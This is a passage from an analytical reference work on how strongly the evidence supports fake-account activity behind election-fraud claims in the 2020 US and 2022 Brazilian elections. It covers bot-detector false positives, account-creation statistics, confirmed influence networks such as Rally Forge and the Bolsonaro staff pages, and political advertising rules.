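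Only 63.25 percent of the users had a label, and it is unclear from the paper whether the 83 percent is a share of labelled rapid retweeters or of all rapid retweeters. If it is a share of all of them, the fair comparison is with promoters' share of all users, which is 0.815 × 0.6325, or about 52 percent. Rapid retweeters would then have leaned heavily towards the fraud claims, which would be evidence about their opinions but not about whether they were real people.

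Promoters were clearly overrepresented among the users who posted copied text. But that text included petitions and calls to action, as one would expect if organisers had asked sincere followers to paste a message.

In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, a study of the next US presidential election, Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024) also acknowledge that social movements coordinate legitimately. They therefore use a stricter filter, which keeps only groups whose members are densely linked by similar behaviour. This lowers the risk of flagging bystanders, but the filter would still flag a disciplined group of activists.

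### Could chance explain the creation times?

For Brazil, the most specific sign of fake accounts is how close together new accounts were created. DFRLab reported that around 25 percent of the new accounts using #BrazilWasStolen were created within five seconds of one another, and 88 percent within a minute.

Such evidence is sometimes convincing. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (2021), a study of accounts from a black market in retweets, found that 3,750 of them, or 70 percent of one dataset, were created on four days in October 2013. But genuine users also join in large numbers at once, and when enough people sign up, many will do so within seconds of a stranger.

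DFRLab did not publish an estimate of how often this would happen by chance, so the calculation here is this reference's own. Suppose that *N* people opened accounts independently, at random moments in the five days between the runoff and 4 November. Five days are 432,000 seconds, so the average rate is λ = *N* ÷ 432,000 accounts per second. The chance that nobody signs up in the *t* seconds after a given account is e^(−λt). The share of accounts that another account follows within *t* seconds is therefore

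1 − e^(−λt).

| New accounts in five days | Followed by another within 5 seconds | Within 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 13% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 50% |
| 15,000 | 16% | 88% |
| 20,000 | 21% | 94% |
| Observed (total unknown) | 25% | 88% |

With 1,000 new accounts, chance would explain almost none of either figure, and somebody very probably created many of the accounts in batches. With 5,000, chance would explain a little over half of the one-minute figure and about a quarter of the five-second figure. With 15,000, it would fully explain the one-minute figure but fall nine percentage points short of the five-second figure, leaving about 1,350 accounts unexplained. With 20,000, the five-second gap would shrink to four points, and the observed one-minute figure would be lower than chance predicts.

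Even the remaining gap could arise without an operator, because the rate at which people sign up varies through the day and night. If about 17,000 people signed up over the five days, at six a minute during the busiest 22.5 hours and one and a half a minute the rest of the time, their sign-ups would produce the 25 percent and 88 percent figures without any coordination.

The finding's phrase "within five seconds of each other" may include a neighbour either before or after. In that case the formula becomes 1 − e^(−2λt), and half as many accounts give the same percentages, so 7,500 would be enough instead of 15,000. However, DFRLab's data run to 9 November. If its count of new accounts does too, the period is about ten days and the required numbers double.

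The answer therefore depends largely on the total number of new accounts that used the hashtag, which DFRLab could publish but has not. New accounts posted nearly 5 percent of the roughly 750,000 mentions on 4 November, so at most about 37,500 of them were active that day, and far fewer if each posted several times. As a rough comparison, Pacheco's data on Brazilian politics commonly include around 3,000 accounts created on a single day, which would make 15,000 in five days. One hashtag would normally attract only a fraction of those, but this was an exceptional week, and an English hashtag could also draw in foreigners. The total could credibly be a few thousand or 15,000.

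Big events bring waves of new users. Pierri, Luceri and colleagues (2022), in *How does Twitter account moderation work?*, followed Twitter conversations about the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the French presidential election of 2022. Sign-ups peaked around the invasion and around both rounds of the French vote. By 23 May, Twitter had suspended 14 percent of the new accounts in the Ukraine data and 8.77 percent of those in the French data. Most new accounts stayed up, though Twitter surely missed some bad ones. Many of the suspended accounts in the French data had appeared a few days before each round, which may point to preparation. But new users generally posted at shorter intervals than others, so frequent posting by a new account is weak evidence that it is fake.

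Pierri and colleagues found another peak in account creation in April 2022, when Elon Musk announced a deal to buy Twitter. Musk completed the purchase on 27 October, three days before Brazil's runoff, so some of the new accounts may have belonged to people who welcomed him as owner.

One comparison supports DFRLab's suspicion. Within days, new accounts made up about 10 percent of those using #BrazilWasStolen, compared with 5.75 percent of users in the Ukraine conversation and 2.88 percent in the French one over periods of six weeks or more.

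### How a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Bot scores have a different weakness. When bots are rare, most of the flagged accounts can be people. Suppose 10,000 accounts discuss an election and 500 of them, or 5 percent, are bots. A detector that catches 80 percent of the bots and wrongly flags 10 percent of the people will flag 400 bots and 950 people, so only about 30 percent of the flagged accounts are bots. A researcher who counted flags would report that 13.5 percent of the accounts were automated, nearly three times the true share.

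In a test on equal numbers of bots and people, 89 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct. Its makers could truthfully call it accurate, but that result would mislead anyone who used the detector on an ordinary group of accounts, where bots are rarer and a larger share of its flags would be wrong.

Botometer can mistake people for bots. For *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) collected its daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months. Nearly half were easy cases, such as members of the US Congress and the German parliament, or bots that openly declared themselves. The rest came from a collection that Botometer's own makers had labelled by hand. The researchers then resampled the accounts so that 15 percent were bots, an estimate of the share on Twitter. At a cut-off of 0.76, which an earlier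 German study had used, 41 percent of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer missed about 80 percent of the bots. When the human accounts were German politicians, 76 percent of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer missed about 90 percent of the bots. Scores also changed over the three months, and 27 percent of one group of bots had scores on both sides of the cut-off.

Botometer's makers knew that users misread the scores. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots*, describe a correction that they had added to an earlier version. It uses Bayes' theorem to turn a score *S* into the probability that an account is a bot:

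P(bot | *S*) = P(bot) × P(*S* | bot) ÷ P(*S*).

The first term on the right is the share of bots among all accounts, which is set at 15 percent. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) object that using Botometer to count bots is therefore circular, because it assumes the share of bots that the count is meant to find. They add that the 15 percent came from an older version of Botometer.

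Gallwitz and Kreil also inspected flagged accounts by hand. They repeated the German study, which had classed 9.9 percent of political parties' followers as bots, and got 51.8 percent with the same cut-off. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts, spaced evenly through the list, and found no bots. They also checked 121 accounts that a study of vaccine tweets had classed as bots. People ran 116 of these by hand, including several doctors and medical researchers who posted under their real names. The other five used harmless automation, such as a feed of job offers.

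In another study they cite, researchers checked 500 participants in the debate over face masks and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29 of them. Many were "simply hyper-active tweeters". A person awake for 16 hours could match the 300 daily posts of the busiest #BrazilWasStolen accounts by retweeting about once every three minutes.

Gallwitz and Kreil go too far when they conclude that nobody has produced a credible example of a malicious social bot. Their evidence comes from two samples, neither about a disputed election. A careful operator could also fool a human inspector. Of the 132 accounts in the vaccine sample, 11 had disappeared before the check, and accounts that break a platform's rules are among the most likely to disappear.

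Defenders of Botometer reply that the critics test a use its makers advise against. *Out of the Shadows* (2021), which studied accounts linked to the hacker collective Anonymous, argues that researchers should compare the spread of scores across whole groups instead of sorting accounts into bots and humans. Yang and colleagues recommend the same, and suggest that researchers who need a cut-off try several. Their preferred method is to label a batch of accounts from the conversation under study by hand and train a classifier on them. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser doubt that comparing groups solves the problem, having found that groups with the same share of bots can have quite different spreads of scores.

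The American evidence from Bot Sentinel is weaker still. In the survey *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, Ferrara (2022) quotes the service's description of its targets as "inauthentic accounts and toxic trolls". A real person who is abusive online could fit the second category, so some of the heavy use of #StopTheSteal among the accounts Bot Sentinel tracked may have come from real, angry Trump supporters. Ferrara also notes that researchers can define a bot as an account run by software, but that calling an account spam often requires judging its owner's intentions.

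### Whether new accounts score higher

Pacheco avoided some of these problems by looking at trends. If the detector makes the same errors every day, a rise in the average score is still evidence that fake accounts became more common. But the errors would change if the detector tends to give new accounts high scores and an election brings many new accounts.

Botometer may mistake enthusiastic new users for bots. Gallwitz and Kreil report that any new account with a single tweet gets close to the maximum bot score from the full version. Pacheco used the lighter version, which Yang, Varol and colleagues introduced in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (2019). They left out account age as a separate feature because including it made the results worse, but the program still divides the numbers of tweets, followers and likes by the account's age in hours. A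 two-day-old account with 100 tweets averages about two an hour, while a ten-year-old account with 20,000 tweets averages about 0.2. If the program associates high rates with bots, it will give eager newcomers higher bot scores.

The developers also tested candidate versions on a collection of accounts from the 2018 US midterms. They had identified the bots in that collection partly by suspicious correlations in the accounts' creation times. A high score and a suspicious creation date are therefore not fully independent evidence.

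Other studies found that accounts with high bot scores are younger, but these studies cannot explain why. In *What Types of COVID-19 Conspiracies are Populated by Twitter Bots?* (2020), accounts in the top tenth of scores joined the pandemic conversation an average of less than 100 days after their creation. *Down the bot hole* (2020) reports that among accounts created between July and November 2018, those classed as bots outnumbered those classed as human. Operators may have prepared new bots for these events, or the classifiers may have mistaken new users for bots, and only checking the accounts by hand could show which.

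This leaves Pacheco's post-election peaks in doubt. He did not assess bot activity among accounts joining the conversation. Anyone with his data could recalculate the averages using only accounts that existed before the runoff. If the peaks remained, new users could not be the cause. His link between high scores and replies has some outside support, since Pierri and colleagues found that accounts Twitter later suspended relied on replies more than other accounts did.

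### Labels, removals and lawful speech

Errors and loose labels have consequences outside research when platforms or courts act on them. The Election Integrity Partnership sent platforms links to posts it considered misleading. In November 2023, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee accused it of helping federal agencies suppress lawful speech. The staff argued that the posts included true statements, jokes and opinions, mostly from conservatives.

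The researchers replied that the platforms made every decision under their own rules and had taken no action on about two-thirds of the links. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a related lawsuit, *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government was responsible for the moderation they complained about. The court did not decide whether officials had acted lawfully.

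In Brazil, judges issued binding orders. Bloomberg's *Brazil's loudest election deniers are kicked off social media* (2022) reported that critics accused Alexandre de Moraes of overreach. He could order specific content removed on his own authority, and companies that were slow to comply faced hourly fines and possible suspension. Carlos Affonso Souza, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, questioned whether suspending accounts was the best response to election falsehoods. But he pointed out that many of those affected had openly called for or supported military intervention, and that Brazilian law does not treat free speech as absolute.

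In April 2024 the House committee published sealed Brazilian orders to X, formerly Twitter. Brazil's Supreme Court replied that these were notices to the company and that the reasons were in separate decisions. X resisted further orders, and the court blocked it in Brazil from the end of August until 8 October. DFRLab's *Bolsonaro supporters launch X campaign before temporary ban, accusing Brazil of censorship* (2024) cites a Brazilian news report that X had removed 223 accounts at the authorities' request, 158 of them under Supreme Court orders.

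These disputes were mainly about what people had posted rather than who they were. One of the accounts blocked after Brazil's 2022 vote belonged to Carla Zambelli, a member of Congress who used her own name. An account's removal by a platform or a court is therefore not evidence that it was fake.

### The records that would settle it

The platforms hold much better evidence. They can record the network address and device behind each login, along with the phone number or email address used to register. If 200 accounts logged in from the same three phones, a small group was running them. If each account had its own phone and years of ordinary use in a different town, they almost certainly belonged to 200 people. Payment records would show whether somebody paid those people to post.

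Even these records need careful interpretation, because mobile carriers often route many customers through one IP address and operators can rent home internet connections to hide their location. Hacked accounts are especially hard to identify because their creation dates and early history are genuine. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* concluded that a second group of accounts in the retweet trade had probably belonged to ordinary users before somebody took them over.

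Outside researchers rarely see such records, and they have also lost access to much of the public data. In 2023 Twitter ended free access to the interface they had used to collect tweets, and many projects stopped. The change also made older work harder to check, because researchers usually publish only tweets' identification numbers, and others must retrieve the text from the platform. Facebook had never shared much about individual accounts, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for searching public pages and groups.

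The effect is visible in the study of the 2024 US election by Cinus and colleagues, who gathered about six million posts over two months through X's ordinary web pages. The study of the 2020 dispute had 568 million tweets over seven months.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires large platforms to give researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing access to public data. Rules allowing approved researchers to request non-public records took effect on 29 October 2025. But the research must concern risks within the European Union, so studies of the American and Brazilian disputes would not easily qualify, and the platforms may no longer have login records from 2020 or 2022.

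## Fake-account networks whose operators were identified

Platforms, researchers and prosecutors have sometimes found out who was running a network of accounts and published the names. These cases are much firmer evidence than bot scores or creation dates. But most of them concern activity before the two elections, whereas the fraud claims spread most widely afterwards.

Facebook named most of the operators in the reports on coordinated inauthentic behaviour that it published monthly from 2020. According to its *July 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020), the company acted when fake accounts were central to an effort to manipulate public debate. It also removed authentic accounts that had taken a direct part, so its totals include some real people's accounts. Facebook investigated and judged each case itself, and outsiders could only partly check the evidence.

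### Rally Forge

In September 2020 The Washington Post reported that teenagers working for Turning Point Action, a conservative youth organisation, were posting identical political messages on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram. The organisers paid the teenagers, who used fake accounts, and the newspaper found more than 4,500 of their posts, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reply-Guys Go Hunting* (2020). Most were replies to news posts, and they generally cast doubt on the electoral process and played down Covid-19, as McGregor (2020) notes in *What Even Is 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior' on Platforms?*

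Facebook investigated and removed the network in early October. Its final count was 202 Facebook accounts, 54 pages and 76 Instagram accounts. Nathaniel Gleicher, the company's head of security policy, attributed them to Rally Forge, a marketing firm in Arizona. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (Gleicher, 2020) identified two of the firm's clients as Turning Point USA, which is affiliated with Turning Point Action, and Inclusive Conservation Group, which promotes hunting. About 372,500 accounts followed at least one of the pages. The network, including its authentic accounts, had spent about $1.15 million on advertisements.

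The fake accounts posed as conservatives from across the country. They commented on the pages of The Washington Post, Fox News, CNN and other outlets, praising Trump and criticising Biden. People wrote the comments without automation. Facebook's software caught most of the invented personas, and the operators then seem to have switched to slight variations on their own names.

Facebook shared most of the accounts with the Stanford Internet Observatory, which could then check part of the attribution. The accounts included the personal profiles of Rally Forge's leaders. The firm's president, Jake Hoffman, had registered web addresses for both Rally Forge and Let Africa Live, one of the hunting pages in the network, on the same day in 2016. Fifteen of the Instagram accounts were created on 5 August 2019, often minutes apart, which is weak evidence by itself but consistent with the ownership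 records.

The personas' opinions also changed to suit the clients. The account @RaulJimenez2020 tweeted as a democratic socialist in 2018, but from mid-2019 it posted almost exclusively in favor of trophy hunting.

Election fraud was a minor theme in the network's content. The largest political page, I Love My Country, had 120,111 followers, and some of its memes promoted Trump's statements about "ballot scams". The Observatory considered most of the network's content fairly standard advocacy and found that the personas' comments drew little response. It also identified 37 related Twitter accounts, which all stopped posting on 29 June 2020.

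Austin Smith, Turning Point Action's field director, called the messages "sincere political activism conducted by real people". That may be fair to the Arizona students who posted under their real names, but it can't be true of the invented people, some of whose portraits came from a website that offers computer-generated faces. Turning Point told The Hill that Facebook's announcement did not refer to Turning Point USA itself (*Facebook removes accounts tied to pro-Trump student group*). Facebook banned Rally Forge but not Turning Point USA. CyberScoop reports that Gleicher cited clear evidence against Rally Forge and promised to act if Facebook found more such networks.

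Facebook removed Rally Forge's network almost four weeks before election day. Before then, the network may have encouraged some readers to expect fraud, but neither investigation connects it with the dispute that followed the election.

### Roger Stone and Steve Bannon

Three months earlier, Facebook had removed a network of 54 Facebook accounts, 50 pages and four Instagram accounts connected with Roger Stone, the originator of the "Stop the Steal" slogan. Facebook staff were investigating attempts by the Proud Boys, a far-right group it had banned, to return to the site. A court then released search warrants from Special Counsel Robert Mueller's investigation, which revealed the network's full extent. Graphika's *Facebook's Roger Stone Takedown* found that almost all the Facebook accounts were fake and that they were used, among other things, to create, manage and amplify the pages. Menn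 and Stubbs reported for Reuters that the network also promoted Stone's books and posts. On this evidence, it served mainly to publicise Stone.

On 9 November 2020, two days after news organisations had called the race for Biden, Facebook removed pages linked to Steve Bannon. The activist group Avaaz had alerted Facebook to seven pages with more than 2.45 million followers between them. The pages spread false claims of voter fraud, according to KPBS's *Facebook Removes Network Of Pages Tied To Former White House Strategist* (2020). Rappler reports that Avaaz estimated such claims on the pages may have been viewed ten million times in the previous week.

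Whether these pages were fake is less clear. The list in Gizmodo includes "Brian Kolfage" and "We Build the Wall Inc", which were openly named after Bannon's associate and their joint fundraising campaign. Facebook said, without mentioning fake accounts or Bannon, that it had removed several clusters of activity for using "inauthentic behavior tactics" to inflate their audience. Its one published example was a group that began as "Stop the Steal" and later became "Gay Communists for Socialism", misleading people about its purpose. Facebook left Bannon's own page online but stopped it from posting new content.

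Facebook confirmed that someone had manipulated the pages' reach, but it was Avaaz that linked them to Bannon. He was also making the same claims under his own name, and the pages gave him additional outlets.

### Iran, Russia and China

In October 2020 tens of thousands of registered Democrats received emails, signed in the Proud Boys' name, that threatened to hurt them unless they changed their party affiliation and voted for Trump. US prosecutors later charged two Iranians, Seyyed Mohammad Hosein Musa Kazemi and Sajjad Kashian, who had worked as contractors for a company now called Emennet Pasargad, which had provided services to the Iranian government.

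The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged for Cyber-Enabled Disinformation and Threat Campaign* alleges that the group probed about 11 state voter websites and downloaded information on more than 100,000 voters from one of them. It also alleges that Kazemi wrote the threatening emails and broke into servers to send them, while Kashian ran the computer infrastructure and bought social media accounts.

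Besides intimidating Democrats, the group wrote to Republican members of Congress, people associated with Trump's campaign, and journalists, again posing as the Proud Boys. The messages claimed that Democrats planned to alter postal ballots and register voters who did not exist. An attached video seemed to show a hacker doing this, but the group had staged the intrusions on its own server.

On 4 November, the day after the vote, the group tried to re-enter an American media company's network using stolen passwords. Access would have let it publish false claims about the election through a real news organisation. The attempt failed because the FBI had already warned the company. The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iran for Election Hacking* reports that Iran condemned the sanctions that accompanied the charges as illegitimate. The indictment is detailed, but no court has tested its allegations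 at trial.

Facebook removed an Iranian network on 27 October 2020 after a tip from the FBI. Facebook's *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (2020) lists 12 Facebook accounts, six pages and 11 Instagram accounts. The network had hardly any audience, with about 120 accounts following the pages and 700 people following the Instagram accounts.

Facebook removed two other foreign-run networks in July 2020. One was a Romanian network of 35 Facebook accounts and 88 Instagram accounts that focused on the United States. Facebook did not name its operator. The other had 303 Facebook accounts and 181 pages in many countries, and Facebook traced it to Truthmedia, a digital media company. Snopes (2020) reported that Truthmedia supplied fake personas to The Epoch Times, a pro-Trump newspaper, and to a related publication.

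The broadest official account of foreign activity is the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), a declassified assessment by the US intelligence agencies. The agencies found no sign that any foreign actor had tried to alter votes, registrations or results. They concluded with high confidence that Russia had worked to help Trump and that Iran had worked against him.

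Before the 2020 US election, Russia relied mainly on people with links to its intelligence services, who passed allegations about Biden to American officials and journalists. The Russian troll farm once known as the Internet Research Agency also ran false personas, and for a time it used people in Ghana, Mexico and Nigeria who did not know whom they were working for. Iran increased its number of fake accounts to "at least several thousand".

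The assessment describes much less foreign activity after the vote. Russian online actors continued to question the results, generally by repeating what Trump was already saying in public. In mid-December, Iranian hackers almost certainly created a website with death threats against US election officials.

The agencies didn't estimate how much any of this affected the election, and studying American political actors is outside their remit. They considered information received up to 31 December 2020, so the assessment leaves out the week before the Capitol attack. The public version omits the underlying intelligence, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

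The agencies concluded that China had considered trying to influence the result but decided against it. One senior officer disagreed, judging with moderate confidence that China had taken some steps against Trump, mainly through social media and official statements.

In July 2026 Trump declassified records alleging that China had collected 220 million American voter registration files. The White House called this election interference, according to *White House levels new allegation that China swept up voter data* (2026). *Many allegations, little evidence* (Frontado, 2026) reports that the records do not show that Beijing hacked the 2020 election. *Declassified China intelligence fails to back up Trump's false claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026) found that they do not change the agencies' rejection of his fraud claims. The allegation concerns data collection, not fake accounts.

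### The Bolsonaro family's staff

On 8 July 2020, the day it acted against Stone, Facebook removed a Brazilian network of, by its final count, 33 Facebook accounts, 14 pages, one group and 37 Instagram accounts. Facebook linked the network to people associated with Bolsonaro's former party, the Social Liberal Party, and to employees of five politicians: the president, his sons Eduardo and Flávio, and two state legislators in Rio de Janeiro.

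DFRLab researchers examined 80 of the accounts and pages before Facebook took them down. *Facebook removes inauthentic network linked to Bolsonaro allies* (DFRLab, 2020) puts the combined audience at more than two million accounts. The researchers' best evidence came from registration data. The Instagram page @bolsonaronewsss, which had some 492,000 followers, named no owner, but its source code contained the email address of Tercio Arnaud Tomaz, an adviser in the president's office.

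Another operator, Leonardo Rodrigues de Barros Neto, had worked for one of the Rio legislators until April 2020. He and his girlfriend, who worked for the other legislator, appeared to be connected to 13 accounts under variations of their names. These accounts posted praise of Bolsonaro in many Facebook groups. Barros Neto's pages also promoted a supposedly independent news site that he owned.

Some pages had mocked Bolsonaro's opponents during the 2018 campaign. By 2020 the network was attacking Congress and the Supreme Court and playing down the pandemic. Followers could easily tell the pages' politics but could not see that political staff ran them. Many posts appeared during working hours, so the staff may have been paid with public money to make them.

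Gleicher said on a call that Facebook "could see that there were employees of these offices engaged", according to paNOW's *Facebook removes false accounts linked to Brazil's Bolsonaro* (2020). He added that Facebook saw no evidence that the politicians themselves were involved and could not tell whether the heads of the offices had directed the work.

DFRLab could not at first confirm the connection to Flávio Bolsonaro's office because the accounts were already offline. Eleven months later, its *Investigation reveals link between Flávio Bolsonaro advisor and 2020 Facebook takedown* (2021) described a link through one of his advisors. By then, some Brazilian authorities investigating disinformation had included DFRLab's findings in their inquiries.

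Facebook removed two more Brazilian networks in January 2021, both run by marketing companies. One was political and the other commercial, according to DFRLab's *Facebook removes assets connected to Brazilian marketing firms* (2021). They focused on the states of Espírito Santo and Paraná. Facebook removed them, like the staff network, well before the 2022 campaign, so these removals are not evidence of who spread fraud claims after Bolsonaro's defeat.

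### The hate cabinet and News Atual

Brazilians call a group of presidential advisers who allegedly organised online attacks on Bolsonaro's critics the *gabinete do ódio*, or "hate cabinet". In 2019 Joice Hasselmann, a member of Congress who had broken with Bolsonaro, described a "virtual militia" that controlled fake profiles. Other former allies gave similar testimony to a congressional inquiry and said that Arnaud ran the group with two colleagues, José Matheus Salles Gomes and Mateus Matos Diniz.

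In February 2022 the Federal Police told the Supreme Court that the group worked in four stages. Its members chose a person or institution to attack, then prepared the material and divided up the tasks. They published the attack on social media and in messaging apps, and public officials and other outlets then helped to spread it. Witnesses told the congressional inquiry that bots did some of this spreading. Bolsonaro denied that the group existed.

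The Facebook case supports part of the story by showing that one of the three advisers secretly ran a large partisan page, but it does not show who gave the orders. None of the three was among the seven men convicted of spreading disinformation for the coup plot, so that judgment does not settle the matter. Neither the witnesses nor the police established how many accounts the group controlled during the 2022 dispute.

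The network around a website called News Atual ("Current News") is larger but much less well understood. Stanford FSI's *Who Are They?* describes more than ten pro-Bolsonaro Facebook accounts that shared links to the site, often posting the same article within five minutes of one another. The accounts also followed each other and used nearly identical layouts. Of the 12 accounts that News Atual's page had liked, five had more than 100,000 followers. Three accounts, including News Atual, had more than a million each.

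Fact-checkers had caught the site publishing several false stories. One claimed that Lula's son had admitted to stealing 317 million reais, and another presented Bolsonaro's lead in one state's poll as a national lead. The article's examples all favour Bolsonaro, but none is about the voting machines.

The article argues that the accounts were probably breaking Facebook's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour. They were clearly coordinated, but they linked openly to News Atual, and a publisher with several pages may well post an article on all of them at once. An investigator would have to find the owner to prove deception. Facebook told the newspaper O Globo in 2018 that it would reveal account holders' identities only if the TSE asked. The posting pattern dates from September 2023, months after the Brasília attacks.

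The cases have reached very different stages:

| Case | Alleged or confirmed operator | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge | Marketing firm in Arizona | Facebook's finding, partly checked by Stanford |
| Stone network | Roger Stone and associates | Facebook's finding |
| Seven pages of November 2020 | Steve Bannon and associates | Facebook confirmed deceptive tactics; Avaaz supplied the names |
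| "Proud Boys" emails | Two Iranian contractors | Criminal charges |
| Russian and Iranian influence campaigns | The two governments | US intelligence finding, evidence mostly secret |
| Brazilian network of July 2020 | Staff of Bolsonaro and his allies | Facebook's finding, partly checked by DFRLab; no finding against the politicians |
| Hate cabinet | Presidential advisers | Allegation by witnesses and police |
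| News Atual | Unknown | Allegation |

### How large the networks were

Rally Forge's pages had about 372,500 followers after several years of work. The first Stop the Steal group gained nearly as many members in less than a day. On Twitter, the 37 accounts that Stanford linked to Rally Forge posted 8,275 tweets in two years, all before the vote. That is 1 percent of the number of tweets about Arizona's felt-tip pens alone.

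The Iranian accounts' share of the Twitter conversation about voter fraud is harder to estimate, because the intelligence agencies gave no exact number of accounts and did not say how many were on Twitter. If there were 5,000 and all of them had joined that conversation, they would have made up about 0.2 percent of the 2.6 million users whom Abilov and colleagues recorded.

The Bannon-linked pages had 2.45 million followers, by far the most of any American case, but that was about 3 percent of Trump's following on Twitter.

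In Brazil, the staff network had 85 accounts, pages and groups. If its operators had instead run 85 Twitter accounts on 4 November 2022, and each had posted #BrazilWasStolen 300 times, like the most active accounts that day, they would have produced 25,500 of the roughly 750,000 mentions, or 3.4 percent. The network's audience of two million would have mattered more than this volume. But followers of several pages count more than once in such totals, and many of them never see a given post.

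In Brazil, News Atual's three biggest accounts alone had over three million followers by late 2023, more than any confirmed network in either country. Facebook had left News Atual online. If investigators found a concealed operator behind the accounts, it would be the largest known case.

The confirmed networks were therefore small compared with the open promoters of the fraud claims. *Disinformation and 2022 Elections in Brazil*, by Alves, Grohmann and colleagues, likewise names public authorities, Bolsonaro's allies and his supporters as the people who spread the main false stories of that campaign. But this comparison leaves out any networks that were never found.

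### Why a missing takedown is weak evidence

Facebook rarely found these networks on its own. It investigated Rally Forge because of a newspaper report, and the Brazilian staff network because of press coverage and testimony in Congress. Court documents revealed the full extent of Stone's network, Avaaz reported the Bannon-linked pages, and the FBI tipped off the company about the Iranian accounts.

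Platforms also remove many fake accounts without announcing it. Facebook's software deleted a large portion of Rally Forge's accounts, and the public heard of them only because an investigation followed. Other accounts fall outside the rule. For example, Facebook did not present the super-inviters' extra accounts as a coordinated inauthentic network.

The published removals are also mostly from Facebook and Instagram. They do not cover fake accounts on Telegram or Kwai, and the US intelligence assessment leaves out domestic operators.

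The more often platforms find and announce fake-account networks, the more strongly the lack of an announcement suggests that none existed. If a hidden network is as likely to exist as not, and platforms find and announce 30 percent of such networks, the lack of an announcement lowers the probability that one exists from 50 percent to 41 percent (0.35 ÷ 0.85). If they announce 90 percent, it falls to 9 percent. Nobody knows the real rate, but it is probably higher for large networks, which leave more traces and attract more attention.

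The absence of a big takedown is stronger evidence against a large fake-account network on Facebook in the United States than in Brazil's chat groups. Facebook's task force could at least search the company's own records for organisers behind Stop the Steal, but WhatsApp could not have compared its users' encrypted messages in the same way.

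## Paid advertisements and targeted messages

Facebook and YouTube sell advertisers access to strangers, so an advertiser can reach them without followers, invitations or fake accounts. The companies also review advertisements before they run, which they do not generally do with ordinary posts. Any advertisement that called an election stolen had therefore passed the platform's review and earned the platform money.

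### How an advertiser picks an audience

On Meta's platforms, an advertiser fills in a form with a budget, dates and a description of the people to reach. The description can cover where they live, their age and sex, and their interests, which Meta infers from what they follow and click on. An advertiser can also upload a list of phone numbers or email addresses, which Meta matches to its users' accounts. Meta can then look for other users who resemble the people on the list, whom it calls a lookalike audience.

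These choices only limit who can be shown an advertisement. Each time there is space for one in a user's feed, Meta's software runs an auction that considers both what each advertiser will pay and how likely that user is to respond. A campaigner could ask for all adults in the state of Paraná and still reach mostly Bolsonaro's supporters, because they were the ones who clicked. Meta therefore uses personal data to deliver an advertisement even when the buyer hasn't used any to select an audience. Advertising brought in 98 percent of the company's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026).

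In January 2022, nine months before the Brazilian runoff, Meta removed the options for targeting people by political belief. Advertisers could still upload lists of people to target, and a party could use its membership list to much the same effect. Google had gone further two years earlier by letting election advertisers choose people only by age, sex and location, or match an advertisement to the subject of a page or video.

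### How Meta approves a political advertisement

Meta first checks the buyers of electoral advertising. *Redes sociais e eleições* (Rais and Sampaio, 2025) describes the requirements in Brazil. A page administrator must be physically in the country and supply an identity document, a Brazilian home address and a taxpayer number. The advertisement must be labelled "Paid for by" or "Electoral advertising" and identify who paid. Meta's American rules are similar, but require an American document and address.

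Next, the software examines the advertisement, including its text, pictures, targeting and the page it links to. People also check some advertisements. The review normally takes less than 24 hours. If Meta rejects an advertisement, it tells the advertiser why, and the advertiser can ask for a person to review it again. Meta may re-examine an approved advertisement later, at random or because users keep hiding it.

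The procedure is weak at the start because it relies on buyers to declare political advertisements. The steps listed in TSE training material include selecting a category for advertisements about social issues, elections or politics. If a buyer skips that step, Meta's software has to detect the subject itself. If it fails, the advertisement gets the same check as an ordinary commercial one.

Meta (2022) reported that between 16 August and 30 September 2022 it rejected 135,000 ad submissions aimed at Brazil because the buyer had not completed the authorisation or had left off the label. The software evidently caught many such ads, but nobody outside the company can say what share, because the number it missed is unknown. The figure also does not measure how many ads made false statements.

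### What the advertisement libraries show

Anyone can search Meta's public Ad Library by keyword without an account. For political advertisements, it shows who paid, approximate ranges for how much they spent and how often users saw the advertisement, and the audience's age, sex and region. These entries stay up for seven years. Other advertisements appear only while they are running, so a political advertisement that the buyer never declared and Meta never recognised as political disappears from the library once it stops running.

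Other platforms disclose much less than Meta. *Nota Técnica nº 25/2024*, from Brazil's National Consumer Secretariat (Senacon), reports that users could search Google's ad library only by advertiser, so researchers had to know who was advertising before they could find anything. Twitter, TikTok, Telegram, WhatsApp and LinkedIn had no ad library in Brazil. Nearly everything known about paid claims of fraud in Brazil therefore concerns Meta, which may look worse than its rivals partly because it published more.

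### Who may pay for electoral advertising in Brazil

Any Brazilian may campaign for a candidate online, but only candidates, parties, coalitions and party federations may pay a platform to spread campaign messages. They must label these paid messages as electoral advertising. The law also forbids anonymous campaigning and profiles that falsify the owner's identity.

Online campaigning in Brazil opens on 16 August, according to *Direito eleitoral digital e provas digitais*, a presentation by TRE-MT, the electoral court of Mato Grosso state. Before that date people may praise or attack a politician, but they may not ask explicitly for votes or spend significant sums. Paid advertising must stop 48 hours before the vote and may not resume until 24 hours after it. In the second round only the candidates still in the race may advertise, according to Laranja (2022), *Irregularities in online political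 advertising during the 2nd round*. NetLab UFRJ's *Irregularities in online political advertising on the day of the first round* nevertheless identified political advertisements running on Meta and Google on 2 October 2022, when all campaigning was illegal.

Separate rules cover messages to phones. Campaigns may not use telemarketing at any hour, or send bulk instant messages to people who have not agreed to receive them, according to a guide from the Federal Prosecution Service (MPF (2025)).

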